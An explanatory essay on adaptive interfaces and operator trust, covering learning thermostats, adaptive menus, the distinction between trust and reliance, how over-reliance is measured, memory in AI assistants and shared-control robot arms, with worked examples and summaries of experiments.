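# Adaptive interfaces that help non-experts perform like experts, and their effect on operators' trust

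## What adaptive interfaces are, and how trust differs from reliance

An adaptive interface changes itself in response to how a person uses it. Google's Nest Learning Thermostat, for example, alters its own schedule after the owner has made enough adjustments, such as turning the heating up when they get home and down at bedtime. It may shift the time of an event, add a new one or change a stored temperature. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the owner chooses how much of this happens without their approval. On the Automatic setting, the thermostat makes each change and notifies the owner. On Suggestions, it proposes the change and the owner accepts or rejects it. The owner can also turn the feature off, or erase the learned preferences and start again if their routine has changed.

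Menus, email programs and mixed-reality displays can adapt in much the same way. Adaptive interfaces might let a newcomer get an expert's results after little training. But operators, the people who use or supervise the system and are responsible for the result, have to learn what to expect from it while it keeps changing.

An adaptable interface is one the person changes by choice. The Nest thermostat is adaptable too. On earlier models, according to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, the owner can edit the schedule's temperatures and times by hand, or turn the ring a few times until the device adds the change to the schedule. Similar adjustments on a couple of days in a row are enough to create an entry, and pattern-matching software determines whether it applies to every day, weekdays or one day of the week.

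Adaptive and adaptable interfaces differ in whether the software or the user decides on a change, as Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) note in *Say It or Grab It?*, a study of mixed-reality displays. An adaptive interface can make the wrong change, while an adaptable one requires someone to stop work to configure it, and that person may not know what to choose. Jameson (2003), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, describes a compromise for people who often press the same key twice by accident. A keyboard can ignore the second press if it comes soon enough after the first, but the user may not know what interval suits her. Software can compute one from her normal typing and leave the final decision to her. Elahimanesh and colleagues built another compromise, in which a cook walking to the fridge tells the recipe display to follow her, and the software works out where to put it from then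 on.

Jameson describes adaptive interfaces as working in two steps. The system first builds a user model, a stored summary of some limited aspect of the person, and then applies that model to the current situation. For example, the email tool SwiftFile summarises each of a user's folders by the words in its messages. When a new message arrives, SwiftFile compares it with those summaries and shows buttons for the three most likely folders. If none is right, the user files the message in the usual way.

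SwiftFile leaves the filing to the user, but personalised automation, such as the thermostat on its Automatic setting, acts for the user in a way fitted to that person's past use. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

### Three routes to expert-level results

A computer can help a novice reach an expert's result in at least three ways, only one of which involves adapting to past use. It can do the expert part itself, in the same way for everyone, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. It can guide the person through the task step by step. The system in *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) does this by adding temporary elements to an existing web page, attached to the parts the user needs, and this kind of help can work for someone who has never opened the page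 before. The computer can also adapt to the person's habits, as SwiftFile does. SwiftFile can't help a new user with empty folders and becomes useful only as the folders fill.

Many claims made for adaptive interfaces rest on automation or guidance that would have worked just as well for a new user. A learning thermostat, for example, follows its owner's habits, but it can also use a motion sensor or the location of the owner's phone to turn the heat down when the house is empty. If the heating bill falls, some of the saving may come from this second feature, which requires no record of anyone's preferences.

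Experiments can have the same problem. Jameson reports a test of TOOT, a telephone system for train timetables. When speech recognition seemed to be going badly, TOOT switched from open questions to asking for one item at a time and confirming each answer. Callers completed 65% of dialogues successfully with this adaptive version and 23% with a fixed version that always asked open questions. But a system that used the more cautious questions with every caller from the start might have achieved much of the same improvement. To show that the adaptation itself helped, an experimenter would have to compare the adaptive system with its best fixed version, or with one adapted to another user's history.

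### Performing with help and performing without it

"Expert level" can also refer to either assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the system's help, or unassisted skill, which is how well the same person does it without the system. A clerk using SwiftFile's buttons may file messages as fast as a veteran but be no better than a beginner without them.

Help that improves people's performance on the current task can reduce what they learn. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) describes experiments with menus that moved the most likely commands to the top. When the predictions were highly accurate, people worked efficiently but were less aware of the commands they had not used, and a follow-up study found that high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. Similarly, *The Psychology of Learning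 from Machines* (2026) cites a Wharton study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice but then scored 17% worse in exams without it than peers who had never used it.

Which meaning of "expert" is appropriate depends on the situation. Someone who will always have the tool may need only good assisted performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that calculators cause little worry because they are highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Where those conditions fail, or where the operator must take over when the system breaks down, unassisted skill matters a great deal. The paper also distinguishes a single mistaken acceptance of a system's output from long-term dependence, the habit of letting a system replace one's own judgment. Each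 can occur without the other. A skilled programmer can accept one bad piece of code, and a person can depend every day on a tool that happens to be right.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Good results from an imperfect system depend on the operator using its help at the right moments. Researchers have often studied this by asking people how much they trust the system. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, call this the most commonly accepted definition. Reliance is the operator's behavior, such as accepting a suggestion or leaving the system in control. *How Can I Trust You?* considers a car that can steer, manage its speed and monitor the road, and describes the driver's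 reliance as keeping the automation on and paying less attention to the driving.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person with little trust in a system may also have to rely on it anyway.

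*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people, meaning that those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

Srinivasan and Thomason found a closer link between trust and reliance than Patton and Wickens did. They gave medical doctors 30 cases with advice from a simulated AI assistant and asked them to rate their trust after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The two studies' findings are compatible because Patton and Wickens compared different people, who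 may well use a rating scale differently, while Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with the doctor's next decision. A trust score from a single questionnaire is still a poor substitute for a record of what the operator did.

Operators base their trust on information that Lee and See group under performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). From this information they form a mental model, a personal picture of what the system does and when it fails. Operators can form a good mental model even of a system that changes. Findlater and Gajos note that a menu of the most recently used commands may be easy to predict because its rule is simple, even though its contents can change often. Training also helps. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quantifying Calibration* that pilots learn the limits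 of their equipment, whereas members of the public often do not know the limits of theirs.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their benefits. They also describe two finer measures than calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. An operator who trusts a system that is right 95% of the time about as much as one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A householder who trusts the thermostat on weekdays but checks it during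 the holidays has more specific trust than one who trusts or distrusts the whole device.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

Calibrated reliance, called appropriate reliance in much of the literature, means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting its output or action when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Under-reliance is rejecting its output or action when it is right. Both are behaviours, so an experimenter who knows the right answers can count how often each occurs.

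Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. The operator accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance is the share of right suggestions the operator rejects, 4 out of 80, or 5%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions the operator accepts, 14 out of 20, or 70%. The operator decides appropriately in 82 of the 100 cases, accepting 76 right suggestions and rejecting 6 wrong ones.

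The overall acceptance rate, 90%, reveals none of this. It looks like the mark of an operator who mostly agrees with a mostly reliable system and now and then steps in. In fact the operator let through most of the errors, and did only slightly better than someone who accepted everything without looking. Other operators could reach the same 90% with quite different judgment:

| Operator | Right accepted (of 80) | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Appropriate decisions |
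|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in the example | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts 90% at random (average result) | 72 | 18 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 74 |
| Rejects only wrong suggestions, but just 10 of them | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% | 90 |

Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies of people using AI advice, point out that how often people agree with the AI doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Eight of the studies reported this rate. The review also found that researchers haven't settled on what to measure instead. One reason is that a person who accepts wrong advice may have made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI didn't cause it. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore made a decision, saw the advice, and then decided again.

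That procedure changes the numbers. If every suggestion in the example answered a two-option question, and the operator had answered each question first, the 14 wrong suggestions accepted might include 9 that matched the operator's first answer and 5 that replaced a correct one. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases of initial disagreement. Here that leaves 11 wrong suggestions, the 5 that changed the operator's mind and the 6 rejected ones, so over-reliance is 5 out of 11, or 45%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 5 cases by all initial disagreements, including those where the suggestion was right. If the operator had initially disagreed with 20 right suggestions, over-reliance would fall to 5 out of 31, or 16%. The same operator's behaviour gives 70%, 45% or 16% depending on the formula, so a comparison between studies means little unless the reader knows what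 each one divided by.

For adaptive interfaces in daily use, the simple shares are often the only measures available, because users don't record which folder they had in mind before SwiftFile's buttons appeared. To calculate even these shares, someone has to establish which suggestions were right. The shares also count reliance as a single yes-or-no choice, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops as a system's performance changes.

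Lee and See warned that reliance is often a matter of degree. In shared autonomy, where the person's commands and the machine's actions combine in a single movement, there may be no separate suggestion to accept. Goroza and colleagues have designed a sorting game to measure this graded reliance. Players choose how much of the work, from none to all, to give a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, and they can change the share as they play. The experimenters can compare both the share delegated and the player's stated trust with what the robot can do.

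## How menus, screens and assistants adapt to past use

An adaptive interface repeatedly records what the user does, estimates what they will want next, and changes the display or takes an action, including in its records how the user responds to each change or action. *Personalizable Directories* (Witten, Greenberg and Cleary, 1983) describes an early and very simple version, a telephone directory for people who have only a small keypad. The first menu divides all the names in the city into 16 ranges. The user picks one, the software divides it into 16 smaller ranges, and so on until one of the ranges is a single name. In a city with 250,000 entries, this takes up to five selections.

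To shorten the search, the software estimates how likely the user is to want each name. It then gives each of the menu's 16 lines an equal share of the total probability instead of an equal number of names. A name with more than a sixteenth of the probability gets its own line on the first menu. Witten and colleagues calculated the effect for someone with 100 regular contacts, each with a 1-in-500 chance of being the next one wanted. Reaching a regular contact would take just over two selections, and reaching anyone else would take about 4.5, hardly more than the average without adaptation.

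After each call, the software updates its estimates. It multiplies every regular contact's weight by a number slightly below 1 and adds the freed weight to the person just called. If the number is 0.95, a contact with a weight of 0.10 would rise to 0.145 after one call, or fall to about 0.06 after ten calls to other people. The software eventually drops neglected contacts from the list. It also sets a minimum for every probability so that unfamiliar names don't end up too deep in the menus.

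### Predicting the next choice

The directory combines the two simplest kinds of prediction. A frequency rule promotes what the user has chosen most often, and a recency rule promotes what they chose most recently. Suppose a toolbar has room for two commands, and someone has just used Copy, Copy, Paste, Paste, Table and Bold. A frequency rule shows Copy and Paste, while a recency rule shows Table and Bold. The recency rule works better if the user has moved on to a new kind of work, but worse if the table was an interruption.

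Frequency and recency rules are often similar in practice because designers usually count frequency over a short period. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006) counted over roughly the last 20 commands. They found no difference between the two rules when they tested them with Microsoft Word users.

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, used both frequency and recency in one menu. Four commands sit above a dividing line, two chosen for frequent use and two for recent use. When the user picks a command from below the line, it moves up as a recent item and one of the four drops below. To choose which, the software compares the older of the two recent items with the less used of the two frequent ones. If the recent item has been used less, it drops. Otherwise the frequent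 item drops and the recent one takes its place.

None of these rules takes account of the order in which people do things. Someone who opens a banking app on the first of the month and taps Accounts may be about to make their usual transfer, even if they have checked their balance more often and more recently. *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (Petit and Chêne, 2025) models such habits as sequences. The algorithm uses the context, such as the day and place, and the user's first few selections to calculate the probability of each possible continuation. It has to learn from one person's short history and keep up as their habits change. Petit and Chêne argue that neural networks are poorly suited to this because they need a lot of data and tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new tasks. The evidence for their own method comes from simulations.

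Petit and Chêne use an example to show why software that learns to predict a user's tasks must also account for how common a task is, as well as how well the clues fit it. Suppose a user makes a transfer in one session out of 1,000, and a certain opening pattern occurs in 99% of those sessions and 1% of the others. The pattern raises the probability of a transfer from 0.1% to only about 9%, because most of the sessions that contain it don't include a transfer.

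### When a prediction is worth acting on

Whether a 9% chance justifies changing the screen depends on how much time a right prediction saves and a wrong one wastes. In an invented example, a command takes 2.5 seconds to find in a fixed menu. In an adaptive menu, it takes 1 second if the software predicted it and 3 seconds if not, because the user checks the suggestions before searching. If the software is right with probability p, the expected time is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, or 3 − 2p seconds, so the adaptive menu is faster on average only if p exceeds 25%. It saves 0.1 seconds per command at 30% accuracy and 0.9 seconds at 70%.

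The threshold also follows from the time that right predictions save and wrong ones lose. A right prediction saves 1.5 seconds and a wrong one loses 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. If mistakes lose less time, the software can be less accurate and still break even.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to software that acts without an instruction. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program. When the user opens an email, LookOut reads it and estimates the probability, p, that they will want to schedule a meeting. It can then wait, ask whether the user wants help, or fill in an appointment for them to check. Horvitz gives each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when they don't. The option's expected value is p times the first value plus (1 − p) times the second, and the software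 should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the system waits, the user loses 5 seconds if they wanted help, because they have to open the calendar themselves, and no time if they didn't. When it opens an appointment window, the user loses 10 seconds if they didn't want it and no time if they did. Answering a question takes the user 1 second either way.

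| Probability that the user wants help | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 s | 1 s | 9 s | Wait |
| 50% | 2.5 s | 1 s | 5 s | Ask |
| 95% | 4.75 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | Act |

Given these penalties, the software should wait when the probability that the user wants the action is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 90%, and act when it is above 90%. If the software can't ask, it should act when the probability is above 67%.

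The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If an unwanted action wasted 20 seconds instead of 10, LookOut should act only above a threshold of 95%. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut lets users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

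Horvitz also recommends that software do less when its inferences are uncertain. If LookOut can't identify the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and leaves the rest to the user. LookOut also learns from use. When someone opens their calendar soon after reading a message, it stores the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. The paper explains and illustrates the rule but does not report a trial comparing it with a simpler one. A program that follows the rule will interrupt too often if it overestimates p or underestimates how disruptive an interruption is.

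### Copying commands, moving them and predicting them well

In *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, Greenberg and Witten (1984) tested the self-reorganising directory on people looking up names. According to Findlater and McGrenere's summary, the adaptive menus gave a shorter path to the names people looked up most, and people were faster with them than with fixed menus. Greenberg and Witten took this as evidence against the published objections to adaptive interfaces, though they called their example highly constrained.

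Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, got the opposite result with menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. Their 63 participants did 12 tasks with these menus and 12 with menus in a fixed order. People who started with the changing menus were significantly slower on the first 12 tasks than people who started with the fixed ones. The two groups did not differ on the second 12, and 81% of participants preferred the fixed menus.

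One likely reason for the conflict is that people can learn where things are in a small menu. Gajos and colleagues (2006) note that Greenberg and Witten's directory had over a thousand entries and that its users were new to it, so they had no memorised positions to lose.

In the break-even example, suppose practice cuts the time a user takes to find a command in the fixed menu from 2.5 seconds to 1.5. If the adaptive menu moves commands around, this practice doesn't help. A wrong prediction still leads to a 3-second search, so the software has to be right more than 75% of the time to beat the fixed menu. If the adaptive menu leaves every command in its usual place and puts copies of the likely ones somewhere else, a wrong prediction adds only a half-second glance at the copies. Finding the command then takes 2 seconds, and the break-even accuracy falls to 50%.

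In 2006, Gajos and colleagues compared the two approaches in Word. Their Split interface copied likely commands to an extra toolbar and changed nothing else. Their Moving interface moved commands from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, pushing other buttons aside. A third version highlighted likely commands in magenta. In the first experiment, 26 volunteers completed flowcharts, colour-coded quotations and edited posters with each version and with ordinary Word. The researchers found no meaningful differences in speed, which they attributed to the thinking the tasks required. But participants rated Split significantly above ordinary Word and ranked it first overall. Many found the highlighting distracting.

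In the second experiment, participants did not have to decide which button to use. Eight experienced users were shown pictures of a series of buttons, one at a time, and had to find and click each button. The order was set so that the software predicted either 30% or 70% of the buttons correctly. Participants were significantly faster with Split than with the fixed toolbars. They were also faster with Moving, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both adaptive versions were faster at 70% accuracy than at 30%. When a button was available in both places, participants used the copy 93% of the time at 70% accuracy and 81% of the time at 30%.

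Gajos and colleagues concluded that copying works better because it leaves the familiar parts of the screen alone. Their data support this only weakly, since Split and Moving did not differ significantly in speed, and a study of eight people could have missed a real difference in either direction. Participants were also divided, and some preferred Moving because it put commands near their usual places, whereas Split made them look in two places. The benefit of accurate predictions is much clearer than the benefit of copying.

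The accuracy of suggestions also changes how people use them. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find country names in a list of 50, with four or eight names highlighted. When the highlighting always included the right name, participants averaged 2.31 seconds to select it. When the highlighting included the right name only 60% of the time, they averaged 2.70 seconds even when that name was highlighted. They seem to have stopped relying on the highlights. Nine of the 12 believed that the 60% version was wrong more often than right.

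The formula 3 − 2p makes inaccurate software look slightly better than it is, because it treats every correct prediction as saving the same amount of time. Users who have seen many wrong predictions look at the suggestions less readily, so correct ones save them less time.

### Accuracy against predictability

A learned model may predict better than a recency rule but be harder for the user to understand. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether accuracy or predictability matters more. They gave 23 people the button-finding task with an extra toolbar of eight copied commands. The predictable version always showed the eight most recently used commands, while the unpredictable version changed them at random to imitate an algorithm that users could not follow. The researchers fixed the order of the buttons and the random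 changes in advance, so that the toolbar in each version held the right command either 50% or 70% of the time.

| Toolbar | Time for the task | Used the toolbar when it held the right command | "Useful" (1–7) | "Frustrating" (1–7) | "In control" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 s | 69% | 3.36 | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 s | 73% | 3.73 | 3.50 | 4.41 |
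| Random, 70% accurate | 176 s | 89% | 4.77 | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 s | 84% | 4.77 | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50% to 70% made people about 10% faster, whether or not the toolbar was predictable. Making it predictable had no significant effect on speed, but people felt more in control and knew better when the toolbar would have what they needed. In a small sample of participants whose eye movements were recorded, people looked at the toolbar without finding the button 41% of the time in the random versions and 34% in the predictable ones, which suggests that this knowledge helped somewhat.

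These results favour a learned model over a simple rule if the model is much more accurate. If the two are about equally accurate, the simple rule is better, because it is no slower to use and people feel more in control. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use of the toolbar. Their task may have put predictability at a disadvantage, because participants spent only a few minutes with each version and had little time to plan around what they had learned. The experiment also had no timed comparison with a fixed toolbar, so it can't show that either kind of adaptation was worth having.

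### Who should make the changes?

Critics of adaptive interfaces object to the loss of control as well as the disorientation. Ben Shneiderman, who co-wrote the 1989 menu study, has argued for "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable interfaces" that give users a sense of mastery. That argument would favour adaptable interfaces, which users change themselves.

McGrenere, Baecker and Booth (2002), in *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software*, compared self-adjusting menus with menus that users customized themselves in ordinary work. Word 2000's self-adjusting menus opened in a short form. When a user picked a command from the full menu, Word added it to the short one, then removed it after a period without use. The researchers turned this off for 20 Word users and gave them a second, personal set of menus and toolbars. It held six commands at first,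 users added others themselves, and one click switched to the full set. After four weeks, the researchers restored the self-adjusting menus.

Thirteen of the 20 participants ranked the personal menus first, ahead of Word's self-adjusting short menus and ordinary full ones. Participants found the personal menus easier to navigate, and felt less in control when the self-adjusting ones came back. But most of the other seven had given up on setting up personal menus because it took too long. Seven of the 20 participants had to be told at the end that the short menus had been adapting to them. The researchers suggest that not knowing this may have added to people's dislike of those menus.

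The study does not isolate the effect of control. As Gajos and colleagues (2006) point out, the personal menus were also much simpler than Word's own, and people may have liked them for that reason. Everyone used the versions in the same order, and the researchers did not compare speed.

Findlater and McGrenere filled some of these gaps with a laboratory experiment. Each of 27 students made the same 200 menu selections twice with each of three menus. Every menu had room for four commands above a dividing line. In the fixed menu, the researchers had put the four most useful commands there. The adaptive menu filled these places using their rule combining frequency and recency. In the adaptable menu, students could fill the places themselves during a break between the two rounds.

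In the second round, the students took an average of 307 seconds with the fixed menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The fixed menu was significantly faster than the adaptive menu. The 22 students who customised their menus properly averaged 301 seconds with the adaptable menu and 302 with the fixed one. Although the fixed menu was the fastest on average, only four students liked it best, while fifteen preferred the adaptable menu and eight the adaptive one.

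This was a hard test for the adaptive menu, because the fixed menu had the four commands the students would use most, which the designer of a real menu wouldn't know in advance. The first round gives a more realistic comparison, because the adaptable menu then had nothing above the line and was an ordinary fixed menu. The students took 411 seconds with it and 354 with the adaptive menu. But the adaptive menu still had an advantage, since it also started with the four most-used commands.

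The times for the adaptable menu also leave out customising it, which took 142 seconds on average. The adaptable menu saved 13 seconds per 200 selections over the adaptive menu, so a user would need about 2,200 selections to recover that time. The researchers based their task on the records of an office assistant who took about four weeks to make 200 such selections, so she would have needed most of a year. Customising may be worth it for the sense of control, but many people will reasonably not bother. Findlater and McGrenere suggest a mixture in which the software proposes changes and the user decides.

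### Assistants that remember how people want help

AI assistants built on language models use the same loop, but they record conversations instead of clicks and can change their behaviour as well as the display. Among other things, they need to learn how each user likes to be helped. For example, a user may want the assistant to send routine work emails without checking, but to ask before messaging their family. In Horvitz's terms, these preferences are the costs of asking and of acting wrongly. LookOut's users could set them by hand, but a modern assistant often has to infer them from complaints and corrections.

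Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested how well assistants adapt to past use. They had a language model play four users based on television characters, with the names and places changed. Each user had 14 kinds of preference, such as how much explanation they wanted, with separate settings for work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users reacted to what the assistant did but never named the setting they wanted. Five of each user's preferences changed, each after something had gone wrong. The researchers then gave the assistant new tasks and checked which settings it chose.

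The researchers compared two kinds of memory. With a memory file, a language model condenses old conversations into a running set of notes, and the assistant reads all the notes every time. With retrieval, the software stores messages or extracted facts in a database. When the user writes something new, the software finds the ten most similar entries and shows the assistant only those. The researchers tested three retrieval systems and one memory file, each with four language models.

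An assistant with no memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, not much better than the 45.2% expected from guessing. The memory file raised this to 59.2%. With each of the three retrieval systems, accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the assistant had learned almost nothing from four months of stored conversations about how the user wanted help. When the researchers told the assistant the right setting, it chose correctly almost every time, which suggests that the memory was the main problem.

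The retrieval systems failed mostly at the search step. In the cases the researchers checked, a preference relevant to the task reached the assistant in only 7 of 334, compared with 60 of 111 for the memory file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All the systems had stored the objection, but only the assistant with the memory file received it and chose to contact the user less. One retrieval system found the old reminder but not the complaint about it. Searches based on the user's latest message tend to find earlier conversations on the same subject, which may not include a complaint about the assistant's manner.

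Such systems are better at remembering facts and tastes. Li and colleagues cite another benchmark, PERMA, in which assistants with similar retrieval memories correctly answered most questions about users' content preferences. An assistant may therefore remember which restaurants someone likes but still keep asking whether to book a table.

The memory file helped the assistant keep up with changes in what a user wanted, but did not help it tell work from personal life. The assistant was right both before and after a change in 25% of cases with the file, compared with 11% without memory. Where a user wanted different things at work and in personal life, it got both right 14% of the time with the file and 22% without it. One user had asked it, in a personal conversation, to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant usually applied it at work too,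 where the user wanted related tasks organised together.

Assistants also did not always follow the right preference, even when the researchers supplied it. They often wrote too much for users who wanted short answers, or guessed at missing facts for users who wanted to be asked. One assistant correctly selected the setting to hide its reasoning, but then added a section giving three reasons for its choice of day.

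## How a machine learns an operator's habits and shares control

Robots can adapt to past use too. Much of the research on shared autonomy, in which the person and the machine steer together, concerns robot arms for people who have limited use of their own arms. The user might use a joystick to steer an arm mounted on a wheelchair, switching between modes to move the hand and to turn it. To open a fridge, the user has to guide the arm through every stage of reaching, gripping and pulling.

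Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a robot arm that learns to help a user from how that person has operated it before. Their method, SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction), relies on people repeating the same household tasks. The first few times someone opens the fridge, they do all the steering and the software records it. Later, when they start to steer towards the fridge in a similar way, the software takes over part of the work.

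At every moment, the arm's velocity is a weighted average:

a = β·a_R + (1 − β)·a_H

Here a_H is the velocity the person commands, a_R is the velocity the robot's software proposes, and β is the arbitration weight, a number between 0 and 1. The person has full control when β is 0, and the robot moves by itself when β is 1. Suppose the person steers right at 5 cm per second while the software proposes moving forward at the same speed. If β is 0.6, the arm moves forward at 3 cm per second and right at 2 cm per second.

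### Recognise, replicate, return

SARI uses three small neural networks. The first, the encoder, recognises the task. It takes the arm's positions so far in the current attempt, along with the person's command at each one, and turns them into z, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Nobody has to name the tasks or list them in advance.

The second network, the policy, replicates what this user did before. Given the arm's position, s, and the task, z, it proposes a velocity, π(s, z). The software trains the encoder and the policy together on past attempts. It cuts a recording off at some moment, gives the encoder the part before the cut, and has the policy predict the person's next command. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

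L = E‖a_H − π(s, z)‖²

The loss is the average squared difference between the person's next command and the policy's prediction of it. If the person moved the arm right at 4 cm per second, and the policy predicted 3 cm per second to the right and 1 forward, the squared difference is 1² + 1² = 2.

SARI trains the robot to match the user's actions. If someone always steers around a glass on the way to a cup, the robot learns the detour, whereas many older systems would have headed straight for the cup. But it learns a clumsy route just as readily. SARI can save a novice work by repeating the novice's own movements, but it can offer an expert's movements only if an expert has supplied recordings.

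The third network, the discriminator, determines when the person regains control. The researchers train it to tell real recordings from artificially distorted copies. During use, it scores how familiar the person's behaviour is, and the score sets β. In the experiments, it used only the latest position and command. If these are unfamiliar, β falls towards 0 and the person steers alone. The software adds each finished attempt to its records and retrains all three networks between attempts.

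Jonnavittula and colleagues used simulated operators to check whether SARI needs all these parts. Without a separate encoder, a robot arm finished further from the intended object. When β depended on the consistency of the policy's own predictions instead of a separate discriminator, the arm rarely helped to lift a glass, even though it had seen the task five times. SARI's accuracy held steady as the number of goals grew to 20, but declined as the number of kitchen skills grew to eight, partly because different skills take the arm through the same positions, where the software can't easily identify the intended skill.

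### Why the robot must not learn from its own movements

When a robot arm approaches a cup, either the person or the robot may be steering it. If the software counts the movement as evidence of what the person wants, it can reinforce its own errors. For example, it might wrongly predict that the person wants the cup, move the arm towards it, and then count that movement as confirmation.

A formula in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. The software scores each possible goal as 0.3 times the agreement between the person's command and the direction of the goal, plus 0.7 times the arm's closeness to the goal. Closeness is calculated as e^(−distance).

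Suppose two cups, A and B, stand 0.4 m apart, the arm is 0.4 m from each, and the person steers straight at B. With distances in metres, B scores 0.77 and A scores 0.62. Now suppose instead that the robot, after an earlier wrong guess, has moved the arm to a point 0.1 m from A and 0.45 m from B. The person is still steering straight at B, but A now scores 0.81 and B 0.75, because the robot's own movement has outweighed the person's command.

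SARI's encoder therefore receives the person's commands but not the robot's. Jonnavittula and colleagues conclude that the robot can't infer a task from its own behaviour. That is slightly too strong, because the record also includes the arm's positions, which depend partly on the robot's earlier help. The person's commands can also change in response to help. SARI does not model this, and *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) also leaves it to future work.

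### When the robot is sure of the wrong goal

The most serious failure occurs when the user wants something new and the robot mistakes it for something familiar. Jonnavittula and colleagues calculate how far off the arm can end up. In the simplest case, the arm moves along a line. The user has taught it to reach an old goal at position g and now wants a new goal at position n. Assume that the person and the robot each command a speed proportional to the distance left to their goal. At position s, the person commands n − s and the robot commands g − s, so the blending rule gives

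a = β(g − s) + (1 − β)(n − s) = βg + (1 − β)n − s

The arm stops where this equals zero, at s = βg + (1 − β)n. Its distance from the new goal is then

|n − s| = β·|n − g|

Suppose the goals are 0.5 m apart and the designer has capped β at 0.6. If the robot is sure of the old goal, β stays at the cap, and the arm settles 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 m from the new goal and 0.2 m from the old one. There, the person's command is 0.3 with a weight of 0.4, and the robot's is 0.2 with a weight of 0.6, so each contributes 0.12 and they cancel.

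A lower cap reduces the error but also limits how much the robot can help when it is right. The result is an average that depends on how people steer. Someone who sees the arm stall may push harder and get closer. But if the person and the robot always commanded the same fixed speed, any weight above 0.5 would take the arm all the way to the old goal.

The discriminator is supposed to prevent this failure by lowering β when the person does something new. It works best when the new goal is far from the old one, because the commands then differ clearly. When the two goals are close, the commands look almost the same and β stays high. The table applies the researchers' formulas to the best possible discriminator, with β capped at 0.6 and the spread of the person's commands set to 0.1 for both goals.

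| Distance between the goals | Average β | Distance from the new goal where the arm settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.6 (at the cap) | 6 cm |
| 0.2 m | 0.6 (at the cap) | 12 cm |
| 0.3 m | 0.30 | 4.5 cm |
| 0.5 m | 0.005 | 0.1 cm |

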